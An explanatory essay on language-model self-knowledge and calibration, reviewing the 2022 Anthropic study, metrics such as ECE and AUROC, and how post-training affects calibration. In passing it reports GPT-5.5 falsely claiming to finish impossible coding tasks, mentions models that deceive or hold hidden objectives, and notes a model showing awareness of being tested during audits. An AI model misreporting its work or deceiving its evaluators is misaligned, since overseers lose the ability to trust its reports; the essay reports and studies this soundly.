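# Will future AI systems know what they know? Extrapolating self-knowledge trends in language models

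## Self-knowledge, calibration and what an extrapolation claims

A language model is a program that writes text one short piece (a token) at a time by estimating what is likely to come next. People ask chatbots that run on language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, about law, medicine, code and mathematics, and some of the answers are wrong. In this research, self-knowledge means a model's ability to tell which questions it can answer, which of its answers are right and which tasks it can complete. The term does not imply consciousness. Researchers usually test self-knowledge much as one would grade a weather forecaster, by comparing the model's confidence on many questions with whether its answers were correct.

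*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, compared four models of between 800 million and 52 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were mostly better at judging their own answers. If that trend continues, future systems should be rather good at it, and several plans for keeping advanced AI safe would get easier. But predicting that future systems will be better because larger models have been better combines claims that need quite different evidence.

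Safety researchers care about self-knowledge because a system cannot warn anyone about an error it does not recognize, though recognizing the error does not guarantee a warning. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point to legal tests in which leading models invented case citations with complete confidence. They also note that software agents increasingly act on a model's output without a human reading it first. The stakes rise if AI systems take over safety work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, examine a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on making their successors safe. The plan ends in an estimate of how likely the next system is to be pursuing a hidden objective, and that estimate is useful only if its confidence is warranted. If the agents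 could not tell their good arguments from their bad ones, human reviewers would have to find the bad ones unaided.

### Measuring confidence

A test of self-knowledge needs a confidence number for each question and a verdict on whether the answer was right. The verdict is harder to get for essays than for multiple-choice questions. For the confidence, researchers can use the probability the model assigns to its answer, ask the model to state a percentage, or look at behavior such as hedging and abstention (declining to answer because of uncertainty). They can also ask the same question many times and measure how consistent the answers are. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, do this by grouping answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and using the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence. A model's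 internal probabilities may be sensible while its stated percentages are unreasonable, or the reverse, so readers need to know which signal the researchers used to judge a claim that a model is well calibrated.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and how often the model is right. Among all the answers to which a calibrated model gives 80%, about 80% are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into groups (bins) by confidence, take the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving bigger groups more weight:

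$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is a different property. It is a model's ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, however high or low its confidence is overall. The usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

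The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. The Brier score responds to calibration and discrimination together.

A hypothetical model that answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and gives 70% confidence for every answer has a calibration error of zero. Its AUROC is 0.5 because its right and wrong answers all have the same confidence, so the confidence can't be used to identify the 30 wrong answers. The table compares this model (A) with two others that also get 70 right.

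| Invented model | Confidence it gives | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on everything | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| B | 98% on its right answers, 92% on its wrong ones | 0.26 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 90% on 60 questions (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |

Model B is badly overconfident and has the worst Brier score of the three, yet anyone who learned to distrust its answers below 95% would catch every mistake. One can also correct its confidence without changing the model, by using answers with known verdicts to map 98% and 92% onto more accurate figures. No such correction would help model A, because its confidence contains no information about individual answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployment. That seems fair for a user who must act on a single percentage, but AUROC is more relevant to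 whether a system can tell its errors from its correct answers.

All three measures can mislead in comparisons between models of different sizes. ECE depends on how researchers draw the bins. For example, model B scores 0.26 with ten equal bins and 0.29 if its two confidence levels fall into separate bins. The Brier score can make a weak model look good. A model that gets 2% of coding problems right and gives 2% confidence to all of them scores about 0.02, which looks very good. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar effect with their small models on a coding test.

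Fleming and Lau (2014) point out in *How to measure metacognition* that a person's AUROC also depends on how well they do the task itself. Someone guessing at random cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones, because the right ones are luck. So when a larger model has a higher AUROC, part of the gain may come from better answers rather than better self-assessment. Fleming and Lau's remedy is to report the ratio of a person's discrimination to the best that an ideal judge could achieve at the same level of task performance. Work on language models more often reports the plain AUROC.

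### How developers make a model

Developers build modern AI systems in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes roughly as follows. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text. The resulting base model has absorbed a lot about the world but makes a poor assistant, since it continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully.

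Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good replies and use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely and penalized outputs less likely. The reward often reflects which of several replies people or an automated grader preferred.

Reasoning training is reinforcement learning with a stricter reward. The model writes out its working, sometimes at great length, and earns the reward only if its final answer passes a check, such as matching the known solution to a mathematics problem or passing a program's tests. This training works very well for mathematics, code and parts of science, where such checks exist.

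According to the same assessment, earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more data, but improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. This makes it harder to extrapolate from the 2022 result, which came from models of different sizes trained with the same recipe.

### Judging, predicting and reporting

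"Knowing what it knows" covers at least three abilities. One is judging an existing answer. Kadavath and colleagues had a model propose an answer and then asked it for the probability that the answer was true. Another is predicting from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. They also trained models to estimate this, calling it the probability that "I know".

There is some reason to expect that judging performance after a task and predicting it beforehand are separate abilities. In *Metacognition about the past and future*, a study of 39 volunteers, people's confidence after the task tracked how well they had done, but their predictions before it were no better than chance at picking out the successes. People who were good at judging afterward also did not tend to be good at predicting beforehand. This does not show that the same is true of language models, but it is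 a reason to measure both abilities rather than infer one from the other.

When a model writes out its reasoning, it matters whether it estimates its confidence before or after doing so. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence in reasoning models, distinguishes between estimates made before the reasoning, based only on the question, and estimates made afterward, which can draw on the reasoning. An agent deciding whether to start a six-hour job needs the earlier estimate.

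The remaining ability is honest reporting. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) similarly divides honesty into self-knowledge, which is recognizing what one knows and does not know, and self-expression, which is conveying it faithfully. Both kinds of failure look the same to the user, who sees a confident wrong answer, but they need different remedies. Training on honest reports cannot bring out a judgment the system never made, and better judgment does not help if the system's replies don't reflect it.

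Sarfati and colleagues offer evidence that the gap is real. They took a model fine-tuned to forecast news events and trained probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity, to estimate whether each forecast was correct. The probes had much lower calibration error than the model's stated confidence, and the same held for two other models. This shows that the internal activity carries usable information about correctness. It does not show that the model knows the right figure and withholds it, because the probes learned from thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, and that kind of outside correction can repair calibration by itself, as with model B above.

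Bowkis and colleagues cite a starker kind of misreporting from OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5, a model the company has since superseded. On impossible coding tasks, the model falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished. Kadavath and colleagues had already warned that if a system learned to deceive, perhaps because pleasing answers earn more reward, any simple trend in honest self-evaluation would break.

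### Three steps in one inference

The optimistic extrapolation goes from smaller models to larger ones trained the same way, then from one kind of training to another, then from questions people can check to questions they can't. Each step could hold or fail independently of the others.

Extrapolating from smaller models to larger ones has the most direct support, because experimenters can test it by training several sizes on the same recipe and comparing their scores, as Anthropic did in 2022. But the trend is not universal. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of self-monitoring tests, a score based on when models withdraw their answers rose with size in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family (from 17.1% to 27.7%), fell in Alibaba's Qwen family (from 30.1% to 11.2%) and stayed about flat in Google's Gemma family. The Qwen result is harder to interpret because the largest model was a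 specialist coding version, so size and training changed together. *MIRROR* (2026), another benchmark, provides a cleaner comparison of Meta's Llama 3.1 models at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with size, but the calibration gap did not shrink. Three sizes from one family are too few to support a general claim, but they are enough to show that calibration does not always improve with size.

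The 2022 result helps least in extrapolating from one kind of training to another, as Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged, because they studied almost entirely pre-trained models. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated about the meaning of their short answers, but that both reinforcement learning for instruction-following and step-by-step reasoning broke this calibration. *MIRROR* also compared Llama 3.1 with the later Llama 3.3, both at 70 billion parameters, and found that accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points while the calibration gap widened very slightly. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a 2026 survey of the field by Liu, Gani and colleagues, still lists the effect of post-training as unclear.

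Developers could settle some of this by publishing calibration results, but they mostly don't. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 did include some. The authors call their review an illustration and may have missed cases, but the systems people most want to extrapolate toward have the least public data.

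Extrapolating from checkable to uncheckable questions is different in kind from extrapolating to larger models, because more data on model size doesn't bear on it directly. ECE, AUROC and the Brier score all require each answer to be marked right or wrong. Every point on a size trend therefore comes from questions whose answers someone already knew, and adding larger models doesn't change that.

Suppose one system is confident in answers that are true, and another is confident in answers a human grader would accept. Wherever the graders are right, the two systems get identical scores at every size. They differ only where graders are mistaken or cannot tell, which is where we would most want a trustworthy system. Kadavath and colleagues conceded that their analysis does not separate the truth from what humans say. Developers cannot simply train a system to favor the truth over what graders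 accept, because they cannot directly grade answers about things they cannot observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this difficulty in a proof.

As a partial substitute, researchers can train a model's self-assessment on one kind of question and test it on an unfamiliar or harder kind, withholding the answers until the end. Kadavath and colleagues did this, training on trivia and testing on arithmetic and code, and success on such a test is evidence about transfer. But the test still requires someone to have the answers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that on tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed, nobody can evaluate performance directly, so researchers have to predict how training will generalize. That prediction requires a reason to think that whatever produces well-calibrated confidence on checkable questions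 also operates on uncheckable ones, and a trend over model size does not provide one.

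## The 2022 Anthropic study: self-evaluation improved with model size

The optimistic trend began with an unusually well-controlled comparison of four language models, which Kadavath and colleagues trained with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). All four shared a design and were trained on the same amount of text, 850 billion tokens, about a tenth of it code, so size was the obvious explanation if the largest model evaluated its own answers more accurately than the others did. These models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the smaller ones got almost every question wrong on some of the tests.

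Some of the tests were multiple choice, mainly BIG Bench, a large and varied suite of tasks, and MMLU, a set of exam-style questions. Others required the model to write an answer. These were TriviaQA (trivia questions), LAMBADA (supplying the missing last word of a passage), GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic word problems), plain arithmetic, and Python functions that had to pass a test.

### Confidence in a lettered answer

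*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* measures a model's confidence on a multiple-choice question by labeling the options (A), (B), (C) and so on, ending the prompt with "Answer:", and reading off the probability the model gives each letter as its next token. If the model instead had to write the answer out, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would compete for probability although they are the same answer, so neither probability would reflect the model's confidence in the fact. BIG Bench by default has models write out the option they choose, and the paper reports poorer calibration in that format.

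When answer options were labelled with letters, the largest model was well calibrated on BIG Bench and MMLU, and even on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. Calibration error fell with model size in almost every case, and fell further when the prompt began with five solved examples. Accuracy also rose with size, but that may not explain the better calibration, since accuracy and calibration had no noticeable relation across the individual BIG Bench tasks.

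The researchers then replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply and calibration got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and putting 20 solved examples in the prompt did not fix this. With ordinary options, a model only has to decide which one looks best, but "none of the above" requires it to judge whether each of the others is right. That judgment is much closer to what we want from self-knowledge, so this failure is more worrying than it might look.

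The models did better when asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated on this task except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. So the format may explain part of the trouble with "none of the above". But the false answers in this test were wrong options picked at random, and many of those are presumably easy to reject.

### P(True): judging an answer

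The researchers used the true-or-false format to have a model evaluate its own answers. The model first answers a question freely at temperature 1, so it samples each token with the probability it assigns to that token. The researchers then put the question and that answer in a new prompt and ask whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A).

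This prompt doesn't identify the answer as the model's own, and "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" points out that language models typically have no explicit way of knowing whether it is. P(True) is a judgment about the world, which a different, well-informed model could make equally well.

Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. Twenty examples made it much better calibrated but had less effect on how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own answers to the same question before asking about one of them also helped, though it did little for code and word problems, where the answers are long.

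"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" compared a model's accuracy on all its answers with its accuracy on the answers it endorsed, meaning those with P(True) above 50%. The endorsed answers were right far more often, and the gap widened as models grew. The paper took this to mean that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them.

The gap between a model's accuracy on the answers it endorses and its overall accuracy can widen even if its judgment doesn't improve. Suppose a model endorses 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If it gets 2% of the questions right, about 7.5% of the answers it endorses will be right, a gap of 5.5 points. If it gets 30% right, about 63% of the answers it endorses will be right, a gap of 33 points. The small models' accuracy was close to zero on several tasks, so some of the widening probably came from larger models answering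 more questions correctly.

In a better test, described in an appendix, the researchers had models of each size judge answers written by models of each size. For any set of answers, larger judges had higher AUROC, which is good evidence that judgment itself improves with size. But small models' answers were easier to sort into right and wrong than large models' answers, whichever model did the judging.

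As a model grows, its judgment improves, but its mistakes become harder to spot. Between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, the improvement in judgment outweighed the added difficulty, so larger models were better at judging even their own answers. The study doesn't guarantee that this will continue at larger sizes. The same result is discouraging for anyone hoping to use a small model to check a large one's work, since the small model is the weaker judge and the large model's answers are harder to judge.

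### P(IK): predicting success from the question

P(IK), the probability that "I know", requires only the question, whereas P(True) also requires an answer to judge. Models could not estimate P(IK) well without training, so the researchers trained them as follows.

1. Have the model answer each trivia question 30 times at temperature 1.
2. Mark every answer by comparing it with the known one. If 20 of the 30 are right, put the question into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The right prediction for that question is then 67%.
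3. Add a small extra output to the model, a "value head", that gives a single probability. Train the head and the rest of the model together to predict the labels.
4. For a new question, read the head's number at the last token, before the model has written any answer.

They also tried having the model state a percentage in words, saw no major gains in early experiments, and moved on.

On trivia questions that the model had not trained on, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was very well calibrated. After training on trivia alone, larger models were better than smaller ones at predicting their success on arithmetic, Python functions and LAMBADA. This is the study's only size trend that involves transfer to unfamiliar tasks, so it is the most relevant one for guessing how future systems will behave in new settings. However, the largest model's results on these tasks were less impressive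 than the trend. The table shows Kadavath and colleagues' results for the 52-billion-parameter model. The four training tasks are all those in the table except GSM8K.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
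| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

An AUROC of 0.606 is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The Brier score of 0.431 on LAMBADA is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always answering 50%, because the trivia-trained predictor gave low probabilities to nearly everything. The arithmetic results look excellent by comparison, but the problems range from 4 plus 9 to five-digit sums and three-digit multiplication, so a predictor could score well just from the length of the numbers.

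The GSM8K row covers a task that neither version had trained on. Training on four kinds of question instead of one raised the AUROC on it from 0.624 to 0.752 with no change in model size. Calibration also improved, although the error shifted from mostly underconfidence to overconfidence. The study tested only the largest model on GSM8K, so there is no size trend to extrapolate.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* tested whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows or only how hard a question looks. It compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different mixtures of text. The test used trivia questions that only one of the two got right, 650 for A and 826 for B. Model A's average P(IK) was 46.3% on the questions only A got right and 40.8% on those only B got right. Model B's was 47.7% on its own questions and 40.9% on A's. So P(IK) does reflect something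 specific to each model, but the difference was only about six points. A follow-up experiment trained predictors of each model's successes, starting from either model. Starting from B helped in predicting B's successes, but starting from A gave no advantage in predicting A's.

P(IK) responded sensibly to new information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18%. When a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, it gave 78%. Hints toward the solution of a word problem raised P(IK), and misleading hints raised it too, but by less. The training data contained only bare questions, without articles or hints.

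The researchers sampled 200 answers per question and measured how much the answers varied, on the theory that a model that knows the answer keeps giving the same one. This consistency may explain much of what a trained predictor picks up. But on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, it became a less useful signal as models grew, because the larger ones wrote many different programs that all worked. A warning sign that is reliable in small models can apparently fail in larger ones because they are more capable.

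### The test on a trained assistant

Nearly all of these results concern base models. The researchers also ran a quick experiment on assistants they had made from the same models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences between replies determine the reward. These assistants looked very badly calibrated, which did not surprise the researchers, because RLHF pushes a model's probabilities toward whatever earned the most reward.

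They then adjusted the temperature. If a model gives option $i$ the probability $p_i$, the adjusted probability at temperature $T$ is

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. At $T = 2.5$, the value they used, a 95% probability on one of two options becomes 76%, and 99% becomes 86%. This single setting largely corrected calibration on three tests.

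With two options, adjusting the temperature never changes which of two answers has the higher confidence. This kind of adjustment would have corrected the overconfident model B of the previous section, so the result suggests that RLHF had mostly inflated the confidence numbers and left the information in them intact. It's also encouraging that one temperature worked for all three tests, since developers could then choose it on questions with known answers and apply it elsewhere. But this was measured on multiple-choice style probabilities in models that had gone through fairly modest reinforcement learning. "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" warned that "more intensive RL training might distort calibration" beyond what a temperature change can fix. Developers have since made reinforcement learning far more intensive, so we can learn little about a 2026 model from the 2022 result.

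*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* also lists as limitations that assistants would be less well calibrated than base models and that some of its methods might work less well on them. The study tested free-form answers on only five datasets, and it describes its findings on size and transfer as "limited in power and scope". Perhaps the most important limitation is that pre-training is a form of imitating people. A model that has learned something humans don't know has learned it some other way, and the study has no example of this.

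### Recognizing questions that have no answer

A year later, another group found a size trend in a different ability, recognizing unanswerable questions. For *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) collected questions from sites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three analysts all considered unanswerable, such as "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" They mixed these with 2,337 similar questions that can be answered from Wikipedia and put them to 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA. A program counted a reply as a hedge if any part of it was similar enough to a sentence on a list of uncertain-sounding ones.

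The score was F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model flagged with the share of its flags that were correct. F1 rose with size in the GPT-3 family, whether the prompt contained only the question or added an instruction or solved examples. It also rose with instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good replies. Vicuna, a tuned version of LLaMA with 13 billion parameters, beat the untuned LLaMA with 65 billion. GPT-4 did best without examples, at 75.5%, against an average of 84.9% for two human volunteers. Both figures come from samples of 100 questions.

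This is compatible with the RLHF result because the two groups measured different kinds of self-knowledge. Anthropic looked at probabilities, where post-training damaged self-knowledge, and Yin and colleagues looked at wording, where post-training improved it. Assistants learn to write sentences like "it is difficult to predict", and a model can learn when to write them from the type of question. It doesn't need any information about its own knowledge to recognize that a question about transport in 2050 calls for guesswork.

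The scoring also favors large models for a reason that has little to do with self-knowledge. A question counts as "answerable" if Wikipedia contains the answer, even if the model doesn't know it. OpenAI's smallest instruction-tuned model answered 2.5% of these questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered 42.6%. A small model that hedged whenever it didn't know the answer would hedge on nearly every question and score about 47%. Part of the rise with size could therefore come from larger models knowing more answers.

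### How far the extrapolation has to reach

The 2022 models span a 65-fold range of sizes. To compare them with current systems we need a common unit, and the usual one is the number of arithmetic operations in training. A rule of thumb for pre-training is six operations per parameter per token, roughly two for the model's prediction and four for working out how to correct it. For the largest model that gives

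$$6 \times (5.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (8.5 \times 10^{11}) \approx 2.7 \times 10^{23}$$

A model trained with $10^{26}$ operations uses about 380 times as much training compute as the largest model in the study. On a logarithmic scale, which is usual for such trends, reaching it means extrapolating over 2.6 orders of magnitude from four data points that span only 1.8.

The kind of growth also differs, because the study trained all four models on the same amount of text and varied only the number of parameters. Increasing computation 380-fold by adding parameters alone would require a model of about 20 trillion parameters. If parameters and text grew in equal proportion, the same increase would require about 1 trillion parameters and 16 trillion tokens. The study provides no evidence on how training on more text affects self-knowledge in a model of fixed size.

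The trend also has limited room to continue, because calibration error can't go below zero and the 52-billion-parameter model was already well calibrated on lettered multiple-choice questions. The remaining room for improvement is in areas where the models did poorly, such as transfer to unfamiliar tasks, where the evidence for a trend is weakest.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, designed most of the 2022 experiments with Kadavath. In December 2026 he published the company's own record of pre-training progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, according to Kaplan, most Claude models released that year had used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that set new records. The forum user backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that the count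 includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, points out that the very largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

### Is size still the right axis?

Kaplan explains these modest totals by saying that algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. He still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimated the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. Over the four years since the Anthropic study, that would compound to roughly 1,300-fold, well above the 380-fold increase in raw computation.

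The 2022 study is hard to extrapolate from because parameter count, training computation and capability all rose together. The 52-billion-parameter model ranked highest on all three, and any of them could have produced its better self-evaluation. Which one was responsible hardly mattered while developers improved models mainly by making them bigger, but it matters now that the three no longer rise together.

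Pre-training loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Kaplan stresses that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterward. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 also had about the same loss, but they scored 127 and 149 according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

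GPT-4.5 should have better self-knowledge than o3 if self-knowledge follows the quality of text prediction, but worse if it follows general capability. The 2022 trend fits both possibilities because none of the study's four models was better at text prediction but less capable than another. The case for text prediction seems somewhat stronger, since the study's well-calibrated probabilities came from base models and the one use of reinforcement learning made the calibration worse. If self-knowledge does follow text prediction, better pre-training methods could continue the trend even without more parameters, but gains from reinforcement learning would not be part of it.

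Anthropic has published one modern comparison that resembles the 2022 design. Kaplan reported results for four Claude models that went into post-training as a batch, from the small Haiku 5.5 up to Fable 5.2. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives their scores for misaligned behavior in automated audits, where lower is better. The scores fell from 3.19 to 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 as the base model got larger and stronger. So at least one safety-relevant property has recently improved with the base model after heavy post-training. But the audits did not measure calibration, and Kaplan called the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested.

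## Why base models are calibrated and why post-training changes it

Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration in base models but did not explain why a program trained only to predict text should have it. In November 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple proposed an explanation of when a base model should be calibrated and why post-training can undo this. Their argument does not involve model size, and this matters a good deal for anyone extrapolating from the 2022 trend.

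### Semantic confidence

The theory is about the confidence implied by a model's repeated answers, which Nakkiran and colleagues call semantic confidence. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" 50 times at temperature 1, and a second model groups the replies by meaning. If 35 replies mean Paris, 10 Rome and 5 Berlin, the model's answer is Paris and its semantic confidence is 70%.

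Write $p(z \mid x)$ for the probability that the model replies to question $x$ with the exact string $z$, and $B(z)$ for the group that $z$ belongs to. The probability of group $k$ is the total over all its strings, and the semantic confidence $c$ is the probability of the largest group:

$$\pi(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(z)=k} p(z \mid x), \qquad c = \max_k \pi(k)$$

A model is semantically calibrated if the largest group is right on 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other level. It's surprising that any base model has this property, because pre-training scores next-token predictions, not the meaning of whole answers.

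### Three links from text prediction to calibration

**Calibration means that no easy improvement in loss is left.** In pre-training, a model's loss on a text is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that text. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of a model that is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. We could lower its loss without teaching it any facts. On each of these questions, we would scale down the probabilities of the strings in the most probable group until they total 60%, and scale up the rest from a total of 30% to 40%.

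On the 60% of questions where the largest group is right, the probability of the correct text falls by a factor of 6/7, which raises the loss by $\ln(7/6) \approx 0.154$. On the other 40%, it rises by a factor of 4/3, which lowers the loss by $\ln(4/3) \approx 0.288$. The average change is

$$0.6 \times 0.154 - 0.4 \times 0.288 \approx -0.023$$

In general, if the confidence is $c$ and the accuracy is $a$, the adjustment saves

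$$a \ln\frac{a}{c} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-c}$$

This is zero when $a = c$ and positive otherwise, so a model can lower its loss by remapping its confidence exactly when it is miscalibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues proved this equivalence for any rule for grouping the answers. They also proved an approximate version, in which a model is nearly calibrated exactly when such remappings could barely lower its loss.

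**Pre-training leaves few easy improvements.** This link is an assumption: training will already have found any simple change that would have lowered the loss and was easy for the model to learn. The assumption is fairly weak, since it doesn't require the model to be close to the best possible one. An earlier proof about the best network in a given class partly supports it, but real training need not find that network.

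The assumption also helps explain why image classifiers are sometimes badly overconfident. Their developers care about the error rate and often keep training after the loss on unseen images has begun to rise. Developers of language models closely watch the loss on unseen text and stop training before it rises.

**An improvement is easy if the model can predict its own answer.** A language model can't adjust a whole answer at once, because it writes one token at a time. If many of its replies begin with "The", then making Paris less likely means changing the odds at that first word, before the model has named any city. The right change at each step is to multiply the probability of each candidate token by

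$$1 + (e^{w} - 1)\,g$$

and then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here $g$ is the chance that a reply continuing with this token will end up in the largest group, and $w$ sets the size of the adjustment. Going from 70% to 60% takes $e^{w} = 9/14$, or about 0.64. A token that always leads to Paris is multiplied by 0.64, one that leads there half the time by 0.82, and one that never does by 1.

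The arithmetic is easy for a model that already has $g$. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a small circuit can do it, though this doesn't show that training would find such a circuit. The hard part is computing $g$, because the model must anticipate what it will say before it says it, but it doesn't need to know whether the answer will be right.

### What the theory predicts

The first prediction is that base models should be semantically calibrated on questions they can answer directly. Before naming a capital city, for example, a model can presumably predict which names it is likely to produce.

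The second is that training on rewards can break this calibration. The first link depends on a particular kind of loss, one that a model minimizes by giving the true probabilities. Rewards for correct answers don't work that way. Suppose answer A is right 60% of the time on questions of some type, and answer B the other 40%. A model that says A with probability $s$ has the lowest loss at $s = 0.6$. If it earns one point for each correct answer, its expected reward is

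$$0.6s + 0.4(1 - s) = 0.4 + 0.2s$$

which is highest at $s = 1$. The reward-maximizing model says A every time, so its semantic confidence is 100% and its accuracy is 60%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to a related problem with benchmarks, most of which score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so that a blind guess is always the better choice. Nothing in the theory says that rewards must do this damage. It only removes the reason to expect calibration, and a reward can be designed to favor calibrated confidence.

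The third prediction is that step-by-step reasoning can break calibration, even in a base model. On a hard mathematics problem, the model usually can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the problem, so the condition in the third link fails. The extra computation that makes the reasoning useful can therefore also break calibration.

### The test

Nakkiran and colleagues tested base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two math datasets (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct) and two factual ones (TriviaQA and SimpleQA, whose questions were selected to be hard for OpenAI's models). The prompts asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, in math only, step-by-step reasoning. The team sampled 50 answers per question, on up to 10,000 questions per dataset, and ran more than 650 evaluations.

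Only base models giving short or one-sentence answers were reliably calibrated. They were about as well calibrated in full sentences as in single words, which supports the idea that calibration depends on an answer's meaning rather than its phrasing. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

Base models that reasoned step by step through mathematics problems were *under*confident. The most common final answer was almost always right, but many individual attempts went wrong in different ways, which lowered that answer's share of the total. If 25 of 50 attempts agree and the rest scatter, semantic confidence is only 50%, although the leading answer is nearly certain to be correct. Underconfidence is much less dangerous than overconfidence, and remapping the confidence scores could fix much of it.

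The team also tested the third link more directly by adding a small set of trainable weights to base models of five sizes and training these weights to produce the model's eventual answer straight from the question. Where this worked well, the original model tended to be well calibrated. But the test covered only one model family and one dataset, and most of the poor results came from step-by-step reasoning, so the correlation largely reflects the difference between answer styles. The exception was the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, which did poorly when answering in sentences.

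That exception suggests that a very small model may be unable to anticipate its own answers. Otherwise, the researchers found no relationship between calibration error and accuracy among base models that answered directly. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers rarely publish training details. Even among models with under a billion parameters, most were very well calibrated.

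This seems to conflict with the 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues that calibration improved with model size, but they measured the probabilities of lettered options, which is a different kind of confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues note the discrepancy but don't resolve it. Perhaps small models struggle with the lettered format itself.

### Base models and assistants elsewhere

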